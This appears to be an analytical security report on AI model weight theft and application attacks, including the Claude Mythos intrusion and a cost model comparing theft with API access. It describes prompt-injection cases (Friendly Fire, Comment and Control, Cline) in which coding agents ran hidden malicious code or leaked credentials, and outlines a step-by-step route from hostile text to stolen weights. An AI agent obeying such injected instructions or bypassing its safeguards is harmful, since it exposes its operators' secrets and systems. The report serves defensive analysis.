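In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eight large companies and about 40 other organizations among the recipients. A small group on a private online forum reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement.

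The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It still had to find the model, and according to VKTR it tried several approaches before one worked. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the missing information through two other break-ins:

1. A group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool for working with language models.
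2. Another group, Lapsus$, used the compromised tool to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI, and about four terabytes of data were stolen.
3. The data revealed how Anthropic had named and located earlier models.
4. The forum members used that pattern to guess where Mythos was.

The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice, and asked for harmless things such as simple websites instead. Nobody reported an attack that used the group's access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's claim that the group still had access. SiliconANGLE adds the original source's claim that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

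Nearly everything known about the case comes from one Bloomberg report published on 21 April, so the many later articles add little independent confirmation. Bloomberg based the report on documents, screenshots, a live demonstration and a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a contractor's systems and had no indication that the activity had spread to its own systems.

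Users gained access to Mythos but, as far as anyone has reported, did not get a copy of its weights. Anthropic could still cut off their access. Because the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article says that users "leaked" the model, anyone who counted leaks by searching headlines would put this case in the wrong category.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He also estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. His reasoning makes it plausible that a state could have used Mythos, but it isn't evidence that one did, let alone that it copied the weights.

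### How the cases compare

RAND didn't assess any of these application attacks against its levels. The last column below is an interpretation of its benchmarks.

| Case | Entry point | Permission used | Known damage | Demonstration or real? | Would a RAND level have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Code repositories | Not public | Loss of source code and, reportedly, image models | Real break-in | Probably SL2, which restricts and monitors copies of weights |
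| LLaMA, 2023 | Release to approved researchers | Probably a recipient's own copy | Permanent loss of control over the weights; no measured harm to others | Real leak | SL1, but only by ruling out the release |
| Mistral, 2024 | Early access for a customer | The customer's own copy | Permanent loss of control over an older model | Real leak | SL1, by keeping the weights internal, or SL3, through an interface that hinders copying |
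| EchoLeak, 2025 | An email with hidden instructions | Copilot's access to the user's data | None, according to Microsoft | Demonstration | No |
| Drift, 2025 | Stolen integration tokens | Customers' approval of the Drift connection | Data exposed at up to several hundred organizations | Real attack | No |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude Code, with a false story about security testing | Ordinary use of the service | About 30 targets, some of them breached; no public figure for losses | Real attack | Not by design; SL3's query monitoring might have slowed it |
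| Mythos, 2026 | A contractor's credentials and a guessed location | The contractor's access to the model | Unauthorized use; no reported attacks | Real intrusion | Not by design; SL3's rules for suppliers might have stopped it |

RAND's security levels could plausibly have prevented all three weight leaks but would have done nothing about EchoLeak or Drift, which is consistent with the scope RAND chose. This comparison doesn't show that a company at a high level would be safe from weight theft, because none of the three leaks tested a developer's defences against a capable state.

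The two uncertain answers depend on measures that RAND included to prevent theft. GTG-1002 relied on very rapid requests, so SL3's limit on queries could have forced it to slow down or open more accounts. But a limit designed to stop model extraction might still allow an espionage campaign.

RAND's SL2 includes security reviews of suppliers, and SL3 expects security across the supply chain to match the developer's own. If Anthropic had applied the SL3 rule to the contractor's systems, the others might not have been able to use the forum member's credentials. But a developer could meet the definition of SL3 throughout such an incident, because an SL3 system should stop insiders from taking the weights, and nobody has reported that these people tried to.

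### Why the number of cases is misleading

The table has four application cases and three weight leaks, a ratio of roughly one to one. If we count organizations instead of cases, Drift alone accounts for more than 700, and the ratio rises to more than 200 to one. Neither ratio estimates how common the attacks are, because the seven cases are well-known examples, not a random sample.

The choice of categories also affects the count. RAND treats unauthorized distillation as a way to steal a model by mimicry. If distillation counts as a weight leak, there are several recent cases, because Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude. If a weight leak requires a copied file, those cases count as abuse of customer accounts instead. Attacks on coding agents would count as application attacks unless the attacker used the agent to reach a developer's weights.

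If the EchoLeak demonstration counts as an application attack, then demonstrations of weight theft should count too. RAND cites researchers who recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models, the matrices that convert words into numbers, by querying the ordinary API. It also cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors that could let one program read memory left behind by another, possibly including weights. Neither case was a criminal theft.

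#### Who has a reason to publish

Researchers who find a flaw in an application can expect a bounty, new customers or professional credit. Aim Security, Cathedral and Hacktron AI all had such incentives. Disclosure is also fairly safe, because the supplier can often fix the flaw before it is announced. Researchers therefore publish flaws steadily, even when no criminal has used them.

A government that steals weights has reason to keep the theft secret, since disclosure would prompt the developer to improve its defences and might provoke sanctions. The three known weight leaks became public because someone put the files online, so we learn from them mostly about thieves and leakers who wanted an audience. The forum members who used Mythos also gave Bloomberg a demonstration. A quieter group might still be using it without outsiders knowing.

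RAND gives examples of how long state operations can stay hidden. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG, which made cipher machines, and used it to read other countries' classified messages for decades. The security company ESET identified 17 sets of malware, spanning 15 years, that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. Many operated for years before anyone detected them. RAND concludes that estimates based only on detected operations will systematically understate how often advanced attacks happen.

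Application attacks can go unnoticed too. An employee whose assistant sends a confidential paragraph to a stranger may see only a normal answer, and a small business may not keep logs that would reveal the theft. But an attacker who uses stolen tokens at hundreds of companies has to avoid detection at all of them, because one alert victim can expose the whole operation if victims share what they find. A thief who copies weights from one developer has to avoid detection only by that developer.

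Disclosure laws add to the imbalance. KQED reports that California requires companies to disclose data breaches, but that no such public disclosure rule was in force for AI containment failures in July 2026. Breach laws mainly protect personal information, so they would often apply to stolen customer records but rarely to stolen weights.

#### What an absence of known thefts can establish

The chance that every theft has stayed secret depends heavily on *p*, the chance that any one theft becomes public. If there have been *N* independent thefts, each with the same *p*, the chance that none has become public is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The values of *p* below are illustrations, since nobody knows the real one.

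| Actual thefts | If 5% become public | If 20% become public | If 50% become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |

If half of all thefts become public, the lack of a confirmed case at a frontier developer is strong evidence that there have been very few. If only one in 20 does, ten successful thefts would more likely than not all stay secret. The chance that a theft by a well-resourced state becomes public is probably low, given what RAND's experts said about how few of these states' attacks do. It would be much higher for thefts by criminals who want to sell or publish a model.

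The short history of frontier models also makes theft rates hard to estimate. Even with perfect detection, three years without a theft would rule out only average rates above about one a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If thefts happened once every 20 years on average, a three-year period would have none 86 percent of the time.

#### Differences in severity

Ordinary cybersecurity offers some evidence that a few attacks can do more damage than a great many others combined. RAND cites estimates that NotPetya, destructive software that spread through many organizations, cost more than $10 billion. It also cites SamSam, a ransomware operation that had reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million by 2018. NotPetya's cost was about 1,700 times as large. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a ransom is only part of what a victim loses, but counting the other losses would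 be unlikely to close the gap.

Nobody has shown that a theft of weights would cause losses on that scale. The public leaks involved an image generator based on a public model, a research model from 2023 and an old model from Mistral, so they are poor guides to what would happen if a hostile government copied a model like Mythos. The lack of reported harm from the Mythos intrusion is also weak evidence of how dangerous that model is, because the users reportedly gave it trivial work to avoid attention.

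The application cases vary just as widely. EchoLeak caused no known loss, while Drift exposed records and credentials at many companies. GTG-1002 targeted government agencies, where one stolen document could matter more than thousands of sales contacts. Counting each case equally would hide most of what a regulator needs to know.

### Conclusions that don't depend on the total

Some findings hold no matter how many cases remain secret. Drift and GTG-1002 were real operations against outside organizations, so the danger from connected services and customer accounts extends beyond laboratory demonstrations. LLaMA and Mistral's model leaked after the developers had shared copies, so a company that protects only its own servers can still lose control of its weights. In the Mythos case, people gained access to a model that its developer had restricted because of its abilities, and they needed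 neither the weights nor a sophisticated attack.

These cases are not enough to estimate the ratio of application attacks to weight thefts, or to show that developers' current defences keep states out. Better reporting could eventually supply such figures. RAND could calculate that accidental disclosure by the organization played a part in more than 11 percent of over 20,000 reported American data breaches because government bodies had published the reports. No comparable collection exists for stolen weights or hijacked assistants.

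Voluntary disclosure is a weak substitute because a developer that doesn't report its failures can look secure. In July 2026, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that the others' silence did not mean they had had none. By late August, Meta had also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

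## What stealing weights costs an attacker compared with abusing access

The argument that attackers who can use a model need not steal it is partly about cost. A customer pays a few cents per question and can stop at any time, while a thief has to spend heavily before getting any answers and may end up with nothing. Theft can still be cheaper for an attacker who uses the model a great deal, or whose requests the developer nearly always refuses. Some attackers also want things an ordinary account doesn't offer.

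### The price of a theft

RAND's budgets for its five grades of attacker are a useful starting point for estimating the cost of theft, although they are spending limits for a single operation, not prices for stolen weights. A developer at security level 3 (SL3) should be able to stop most criminal syndicates (OC3), so the $10 million limit for a standard state operation (OC4) is a reasonable guess at the cost of stealing that developer's weights.

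The true figure could be much higher or lower. It could be higher because some attempts fail. RAND defines most of its levels by the attackers that a system can "likely" thwart, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that "likely" could be given a probability. If each operation costs $10 million and one in five succeeds, a successful theft costs $50 million on average. The figure could be lower because, as RAND notes, states reuse their tools. An unknown flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a spy agency that already has one pays far less to use it again.

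Staff costs also make the $10 million uncertain. An OC4 operation uses the equivalent of 100 people for a year. At $100,000 each, their pay alone would use up the whole budget, so the figure only makes sense for a state that pays less or already employs them for other work.

A thief then needs hardware to run the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the price of an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, at roughly $40,000. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 13, costing about $520,000. A three-terabyte model would need at least 38, costing about $1.5 million, which is more than an OC3 group's $1 million budget. The thief could compress the weights to use fewer chips. Renting chips is also possible, but cloud companies keep records of their customers.

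The longer a theft takes, the more likely the developer is to notice. Zhang cites the security company Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a victim's systems before detection. A thief with 14 days would have to move about 3 gigabytes an hour to copy one terabyte. About 6 percent of the intruders stayed for more than a year, which would allow a much slower transfer. These figures leave out intruders whom nobody found.

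An attacker who is discovered can lose more than the failed operation. The developer repairs the flaws the attacker used, other organizations learn to recognize the attacker's tools, and governments may respond with arrests or sanctions. The calculation below leaves out this risk because it is hard to price.

### The price of access

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A customer whose traffic is three-quarters input and one-quarter output would pay an average of $20 per million tokens. Jobs that can wait cost half as much.

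The table below shows how much use each of RAND's budgets would buy at $20 per million. The last column assumes that the model refuses nine out of ten requests and that refused requests cost as much as successful ones.

| Grade | Budget limit | Tokens if every request succeeds | Useful tokens if one request in ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 50 million | 5 million |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 500 million | 50 million |
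| OC3 | $1 million | 50 billion | 5 billion |
| OC4 | $10 million | 500 billion | 50 billion |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 50 trillion | 5 trillion |

Even an attacker with the smallest budget can buy a lot of help from AI models. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 55.6 percent of them within a budget of 80 cents per attempt, and 74.4 percent when it could spend more. Real companies are harder targets than these exercises, which have a known solution and no security team watching, but an amateur (OC1) attacker with $1,000 could still pay for 1,250 attempts at 80 cents each.

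Attackers who want to hide also have to pay for accounts. They can register under a false name or buy a stolen key, which can make access almost free until the key's owner notices the charges. Bans make false accounts more expensive because attackers have to replace them. If an account costs $100 to set up and the developer closes it after 10 million tokens (both invented figures), bans add $10 to the price of every million tokens.

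Rate limits force heavy users to choose between one conspicuous account and many small ones. OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows 500,000 Astra tokens a minute, or 720 million a day. The highest allows 40 million a minute, or about 58 billion a day, which would cost more than $1.1 million at $20 per million tokens. Customers reach the higher tiers by spending more, so an attacker's new account can't start there.

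### When theft becomes cheaper

A simple formula compares the two routes. It uses four quantities:

- *F* is the fixed cost of the theft.
- *a* is the access price per million tokens.
- *r* is the share of requests that succeed, from 0 to 1.
- *s* is the cost of running the stolen weights, per million tokens.

Suppose the attacker needs *N* million tokens of successful use. A customer has to send 1/*r* requests for each success, so access costs *N* × *a*/*r*. Theft costs *F* + *N* × *s*. Setting the two equal and solving for *N* gives the break-even point:

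*N* = *F* / (*a*/*r* − *s*)

Theft is cheaper than abusing access only above this amount of use. If *a*/*r* is no greater than *s*, theft is not cheaper at any amount of use.

The examples below assume that *a* is $20, from Astra's prices, and *s* is $5, the upper end of RAND's 2024 estimate. The two values of *F* are the budget limits for OC4 and OC5. The values of *r* are illustrative because the real refusal rate depends on the task and the attacker's skill.

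| Cost of theft | Share of requests that succeed | Break-even use | Cost of either route at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | About 670 billion tokens | $13.3 million |
| $10 million | 0.1 | About 51 billion tokens | $10.3 million |
| $1 billion | 1 | About 67 trillion tokens | $1.33 billion |
| $1 billion | 0.1 | About 5.1 trillion tokens | $1.03 billion |

Few attackers need 670 billion tokens of text. A 300-word scam letter takes about 400 tokens, so that would be enough for nearly 1.7 billion letters. Even if the model refused nine requests in ten, a fraudster would have to produce about 128 million letters before stealing the weights for $10 million became cheaper than abusing access.

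Agents use far more tokens than letter writing does, because they read files, run tools and try again when something fails. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could use more tokens. A large hacking operation could therefore use billions of tokens. One Astra account in the highest tier could process 670 billion in less than 12 days, though the bill would make the account hard to overlook. The same account would have to run nonstop for more than three years before its bill reached the $1 billion cost of theft.

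### How much the assumptions matter

Making theft 100 times as expensive makes the break-even point 100 times as high, so better weight security increases the amount of use needed to justify a theft. For a state that already has the tools and could carry out the operation for $1 million, the break-even point falls to about 67 billion tokens, assuming no refusals.

Lower access prices raise the break-even point. At the half-price rate for jobs that can wait, *a* falls to $10 and break-even rises to 2 trillion tokens. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, or $4 per million with the same mix. This is less than the assumed $5 cost of running stolen weights, so stealing Sol would not save money if every request succeeded. If only one request in ten succeeded, access would cost $40 per million useful tokens, and a $10 million theft would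 become cheaper above about 290 billion tokens. Both results assume the same *s* for Sol as for Astra, but Sol probably costs less to run.

RAND's $5 estimate is also old, and neither it nor OpenAI's prices show what a thief would pay to run Astra. OpenAI can keep its chips busy by serving many customers at once, but a thief who buys a cluster and uses it for an hour a day would pay much more per token. If *s* were $15, the break-even point with no refusals would triple to 2 trillion tokens.

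The formula probably overstates the cost of refusals, because a refusal is usually short and the attacker pays for the question but little output. With the mix of tokens assumed here, a request that would cost $20 if it succeeded costs about $7.50 if the model refuses it immediately. Nine refusals and one success then cost $87.50 instead of $200, and the break-even point for a $10 million theft rises from 51 billion tokens to about 121 billion.

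Bans have the opposite effect because they make access more expensive. If the model refuses no requests, adding $10 per million tokens for replacement accounts lowers the break-even point from 670 billion tokens to 400 billion. Catching abuse quickly therefore makes theft relatively more attractive, unless the developer also protects its weights better. The same is true of stricter refusals.

### What the formula leaves out

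The formula treats a stolen model only as a cheaper source of the same answers. If the theft also brings the thief other benefits worth *V*, the fixed cost in the formula becomes *F* − *V*. When *V* exceeds *F*, theft is worthwhile even if the thief hardly uses the model.

Privacy is one such benefit, because the developer can't watch a private copy the way Anthropic watched GTG-1002. Zhang borrows a distinction from cybersecurity between infrastructure an attacker owns and infrastructure an intermediary owns and can withdraw at any moment. An API account is the second kind, but the developer can't withdraw stolen weights on the thief's own machines.

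Owning a copy also lets the thief remove safeguards once instead of getting around them with every request. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for Astra, so customers can't retrain it to stop refusing, but a thief could. Researchers have undone the safety training of older models for small sums, so this would probably add little to the cost of a theft.

A stolen copy of the weights is permanent, which matters if the developer might raise its prices, retire the model or block users in a particular country. But the copy doesn't improve, so a thief who wants to keep up with the frontier has to steal again or learn to train better models, while a customer gets the new version the day it is released.

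A thief can also sell copies. Five buyers paying $2 million each would cover the cost of a $10 million theft, although every sale gives the developer another chance to discover it. Someone who wants to hurt the developer could instead publish the weights and destroy its lead over its rivals. The value of either plan doesn't depend on how many tokens the thief uses.

#### Abilities that the public cannot buy

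Under the formula, theft has the clearest advantage when a developer withholds an ability altogether. As *r* approaches zero, *a*/*r* becomes enormous and the break-even point falls towards zero. The attacker then only has to decide whether the ability is worth the cost of stealing it.

GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview are current examples. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers. An ordinary subscriber can't get those functions even by buying as many tokens as the rate limits allow.

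Some evidence suggests that such abilities are valuable. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that disclosures of software vulnerabilities spiked around the time of Mythos Preview, with 21 notable organizations disclosing around 1,500 serious ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, takes this as a sign that AI is finding flaws in large numbers. The timing alone isn't enough to tell how many of them Mythos found. Disclosure lets software makers repair the flaws, so a thief who obtained the model later would find fewer left to exploit.

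An attacker can also reach a withheld ability without stealing the weights. The group that used Mythos without permission got in with a contractor's credentials. Another attacker could pose as a legitimate security company. eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* (2026), a software vendor's price guide, lists a specialist OpenAI cyber model at $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, or about $28 per million tokens with the mix used above. An impostor who passed OpenAI's checks would pay that price instead of $10 million. How attractive theft is therefore depends on how carefully developers vet the people they give special access to.

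### Open-weight models as a third option

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model gets many of the advantages of theft without having to steal anything, so *F* in the formula falls to almost zero. Attackers who don't mind using someone else's servers can also rent access to one. Zhang reports that Moonshot AI charged $3 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.5 in April 2026, about one-seventeenth of Astra's price.

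The attacker gives up the newest abilities. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

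Other estimates differ. The AI newsletter Interconnects reports that the gap on the same index has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1. It warns that Epoch tests models in a simple set-up, unlike the coding software in which developers train them. The forum post *How far behind are open models* concludes from a comparison with private benchmarks that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be nearer eight months.

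For many tasks, even eight months makes little difference. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models commercially successful. On Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1 percent of the exercises within the 80-cent limit, compared with 55.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. This is only one benchmark, and a dollar limit favors cheaper models. But DeepSeek's model also did better without the limit, solving 86.3 percent compared with 74.4 percent for Opus.

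The gap can be small in biology as well. Zhang cites OpenAI's tests of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Developers of open-weight models often know less about such risks. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of their proposed approaches to evaluation, while most met none.

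The lag also gives a rough idea of how much a theft has to be worth to the attacker. If an open-weight model will match the stolen one in four months, a $10 million theft costs $2.5 million per month of advantage, and a $1 billion theft costs $250 million per month. An eight-month lag would halve these figures. They assume that the thief gets the model on the day of its release and that open-weight models catch up in the ability the thief wants. Open-weight models may catch up on general benchmarks but still lag in hacking or weapons design.

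### Which attackers have a reason to steal

#### Criminals

Most criminals would lose money by stealing a frontier model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) describes nine types of cyberattack and matches each to one of RAND's grades. At OC1, an amateur breaks into a company's email and changes the bank details on an invoice. In one real case, a man redirected $470,000 by impersonating a construction company's employee. He would have needed at most a text generator, and $1,000 of access to one would have been more than enough.

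Ransomware groups have larger budgets, but a theft would still be a poor investment. Murray and colleagues assume that an OC3 group seeks an average ransom of about $100,000 from small and medium-sized companies, or $1 million from large ones. The group would have to collect 100 of the smaller ransoms or ten of the larger ones to recover $10 million. An open-weight model could probably help with much of the same work. Terrorists usually have less money. Zhang cites a study of 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000.

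If a disgruntled employee sold a criminal group a copy of the weights for $50,000, the break-even point with no refusals would fall to about 3.3 billion tokens, which a busy group might use. The group would still need enough hardware to run the model, so it might do better to resell the copy. Protection against insiders therefore matters even when the likely buyers could never afford a break-in.

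#### Companies

Among attackers, only a company that serves the public would easily reach the break-even point of 670 billion tokens. With a million users who each need 10,000 tokens a day, it would get there in 67 days. But it would have to hide the source of its product from customers, investors and courts, and a legitimate business has a great deal to lose from a lawsuit.

Distillation is cheaper than stealing weights and easier to deny. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Moonshot AI. If each had used 10,000 tokens at $20 per million, they would have cost about $600,000 in total, or 6 percent of the assumed cost of a theft. Distillation would only produce an imitation, but a rival with chips and skilled staff can also train its own model. Brundage hopes security will make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. If theft cost $1 billion, that would already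 be true of a model that cost $200 million to train, at least for companies able to train one.

#### States

States can afford to steal weights and have the strongest reasons to do so, because they value secrecy and the abilities developers withhold more than cheap tokens. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and says the American Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to them in 2020. A $10 million theft would be a small part of either budget. A $1 billion operation would exceed North Korea's entire estimated cyber spending, but the largest powers could still afford it. Brundage notes that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost about $1 billion.

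States also use ordinary access when it is good enough. GTG-1002 worked through Claude Code, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have found other state-associated groups using their tools. This is consistent with the cost comparison, since an account is enough for routine hacking and losing one does little damage. The same states may also be trying to steal weights. A state can use a public model for everyday work and save an expensive theft operation for a model it can't buy access to.

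## Whether a hijacked coding agent can reach a developer's weights

An attacker might be able to reach a developer's model weights by hijacking the developer's own coding agents. These agents read text from outside the company, such as code libraries and bug reports, and some can run programs on the company's machines. If hidden instructions in that text could give an attacker access to the weights, a weight security standard would have to cover prompt injection. If other defences reliably stopped the attacker first, separate teams could handle application security and weight security under separate rules.

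### RAND's estimate

RAND's 38 attack vectors include "prompt-triggered code execution", in which an attacker writes a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model that can run code. One of RAND's two examples is MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python programs. It ran an attacker's code, which could read the application's private settings and tie up its server with a program that never finished. In the other example, security testers at NVIDIA found a similar flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models.

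The experts gave this vector a score of 2 for amateurs (OC1), which means a 20 to 40 percent chance of success. Professionals working alone (OC2) scored 3, or 40 to 60 percent, and the three higher grades scored 4, or 60 to 80 percent. This was the only one of the five AI-specific vectors on which amateurs scored above 1.

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed several other attacks to steal them, so these figures are not the chance of stealing a model. The scores also assume that the victim has only SL1 protections. Most of the experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, and RAND marked this score as one that could change quickly. Both of RAND's examples were applications built on a model, not agents working inside an AI developer.

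RAND's rule for assigning defences would put defences against this vector at SL1, because amateurs score above 1 on it. SL1 includes general measures that would limit the damage, such as giving each account as few permissions as possible. But measures aimed at the model itself, such as training it on hostile prompts, first appear at SL2.

The definition also leaves out an agent that gives away a password without running any of the attacker's code. RAND covers later use of that password under a different vector, exploitation of exposed credentials, on which even amateurs score 3. A security team that looked only for malicious code could therefore miss an easier route.

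### The steps from hostile text to stolen weights

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a new version of an open-source library, and an engineer at an AI developer asks an agent to check that version. To steal the company's weights this way, the attacker has to complete six steps.

| Step | What the attacker needs | Control that would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The text reaches the agent | Somewhere to write that the agent will read | Let only trusted people start the agent, and quarantine outside material until someone has screened it |
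| The agent obeys | Instructions that the model accepts as part of its task | A separate program that checks each action against a policy; training and classifiers only lower the odds |
| The agent can do something useful | Permission to run programs, or a credential within reach | Allow only the tools the task requires, and keep credentials off the agent's machine |
| The attacker reaches the weight store | A network route and an account that opens the store | Separate networks, two-person approval, and credentials that work only from approved machines |
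| The attacker reads usable weights | Permission to read whole files, and the keys to decrypt them | An interface that runs the model but hinders copying, with the keys stored elsewhere |
| The weights leave the company | Enough bandwidth and time | A cap on total outgoing data, and an alarm for large transfers |

The agent doesn't have to complete every step itself, because a human attacker can take over if it leaks an employee's credential. A company can make this harder by issuing credentials that expire within minutes or that work only on its own network.

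An attacker may also find copies of the weights that are easier to steal than those in the main store. RAND warns about copies that the security team has forgotten, such as checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and files that a researcher meant to keep for a day. It scores the theft of less secure copies of sensitive data at 2 for amateurs and 5 for states. A hijacked agent on a research server could look for such files without accessing the main store.

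The agent could also add a subtle flaw to the company's own software, which a trusted server later runs next to the weights. Network separation wouldn't stop this, because the company itself would move the code across the boundary. Independent review of the agent's changes might prevent this, as might a rule that servers accept only tested and signed code.

### Evidence that attackers can take the early steps

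#### Friendly Fire

Friendly Fire, a demonstration by Khlaaf and Milanov for the AI Now Institute, covers the first three steps. They added a malicious program and misleading documentation to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up geographic locations. They then asked Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to test the library's security. Because of the documentation, both agents treated the malicious program as a tool for the test and ran it without asking the user.

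Both agents ran in modes where a classifier approves routine commands so that the user can leave a long task running. Neither needed plug-ins or unusual settings. Khlaaf and Milanov designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files weren't part of the original library but ran the program anyway.

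Khlaaf and Milanov say they repeated the attack successfully many times but don't give a success rate. They also mention a cruder attack, in which the maintainer of jqwik, a software testing tool, added an instruction for coding agents to delete its tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped. The model therefore blocks some attacks at the second step, but a developer can't count on it to block a well-disguised one.

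The Friendly Fire test ended once the program ran. Khlaaf and Milanov didn't try to escape a sandbox, gain higher privileges or move to another machine. They cite two known flaws in Claude Code's sandbox as a reason not to rely on sandboxing, but their test doesn't show that an attacker starting inside a well-built sandbox could get out.

#### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three agents that work on the code-hosting site GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* explains that hostile text in a comment or in the title of a proposed change could make the agents reveal keys and access tokens. The attacker could also collect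 the stolen credentials through GitHub, without needing another server.

The Anthropic and Google agents could start automatically when a stranger posted something. An employee had to assign the attacker's request to Copilot, but GitHub's normal view hid the malicious part.

Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, reports getting past three extra layers of protection in Copilot. One removed sensitive settings from the commands the agent ran, another scanned its output for secrets, and a firewall limited which sites it could contact. The firewall had to allow GitHub because the agent needed it to do its job.

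All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid Guan $100 and blocked the command he had used, although it said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's instructions. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of its design. Guan argues that blocking individual commands is futile because other commands do the same thing. He says companies should instead allow each agent only the few tools and secrets it needs.

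These were demonstrations, and they don't apply to every project. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code. A project is at risk when its owners override this default or let outsiders trigger an agent in some other way.

#### The Cline release

Someone actually misused a stolen credential in the case of Cline, an open-source coding tool that had passed 5 million installations. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up a Claude agent to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands while reading it.

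The agent could read the project's code on GitHub but not change it. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated process that published new versions of Cline every night. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* explains that an attacker who controlled the agent could put malicious files in the cache. The nightly process would then load those files and expose the credentials it used to publish Cline.

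Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and sent several reminders, but Cline didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February. Rizwan (2026) gives Cline's account in *Post-mortem*. The company removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages, so the exposed token still worked. On 17 February, an unknown person used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. That version remained available for about eight hours.

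Rizwan says the release contained no malicious code and that nobody accessed user data. The company checked its published versions against its source code and found no other unauthorized releases. The intruder could have used the same token to deliver malware, so the damage was small because of what the intruder chose to do.

The unauthorized release is confirmed, but it is only plausible that the intruder got the token by hijacking the agent with a prompt injection. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and he considers the agent the most obvious way in. But he says it is unclear whether the intruder started there.

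If the inference is right, the attacker used a low-privilege agent to reach a much more sensitive system. An AI developer could have the same problem if its agents share a cache or a build server with the machines that run its models. But a publishing token is a short string of text, whereas a thief who wanted weights would still have to read and move terabytes.

### Multiplying the chances

Success in the early steps needn't mean a high chance of theft, as the rough calculation below shows. The percentages are invented. Each is the chance of completing a step after completing all the earlier ones.

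| Step | Chance of completing the step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The text reaches the agent | 90% | 90% |
| The agent obeys | 30% | 27% |
| The agent can do something useful | 50% | 13.5% |
| The attacker reaches the weight store | 10% | 1.35% |
| The attacker reads usable weights | 20% | 0.27% |
| The weights leave the company | 10% | 0.027% |

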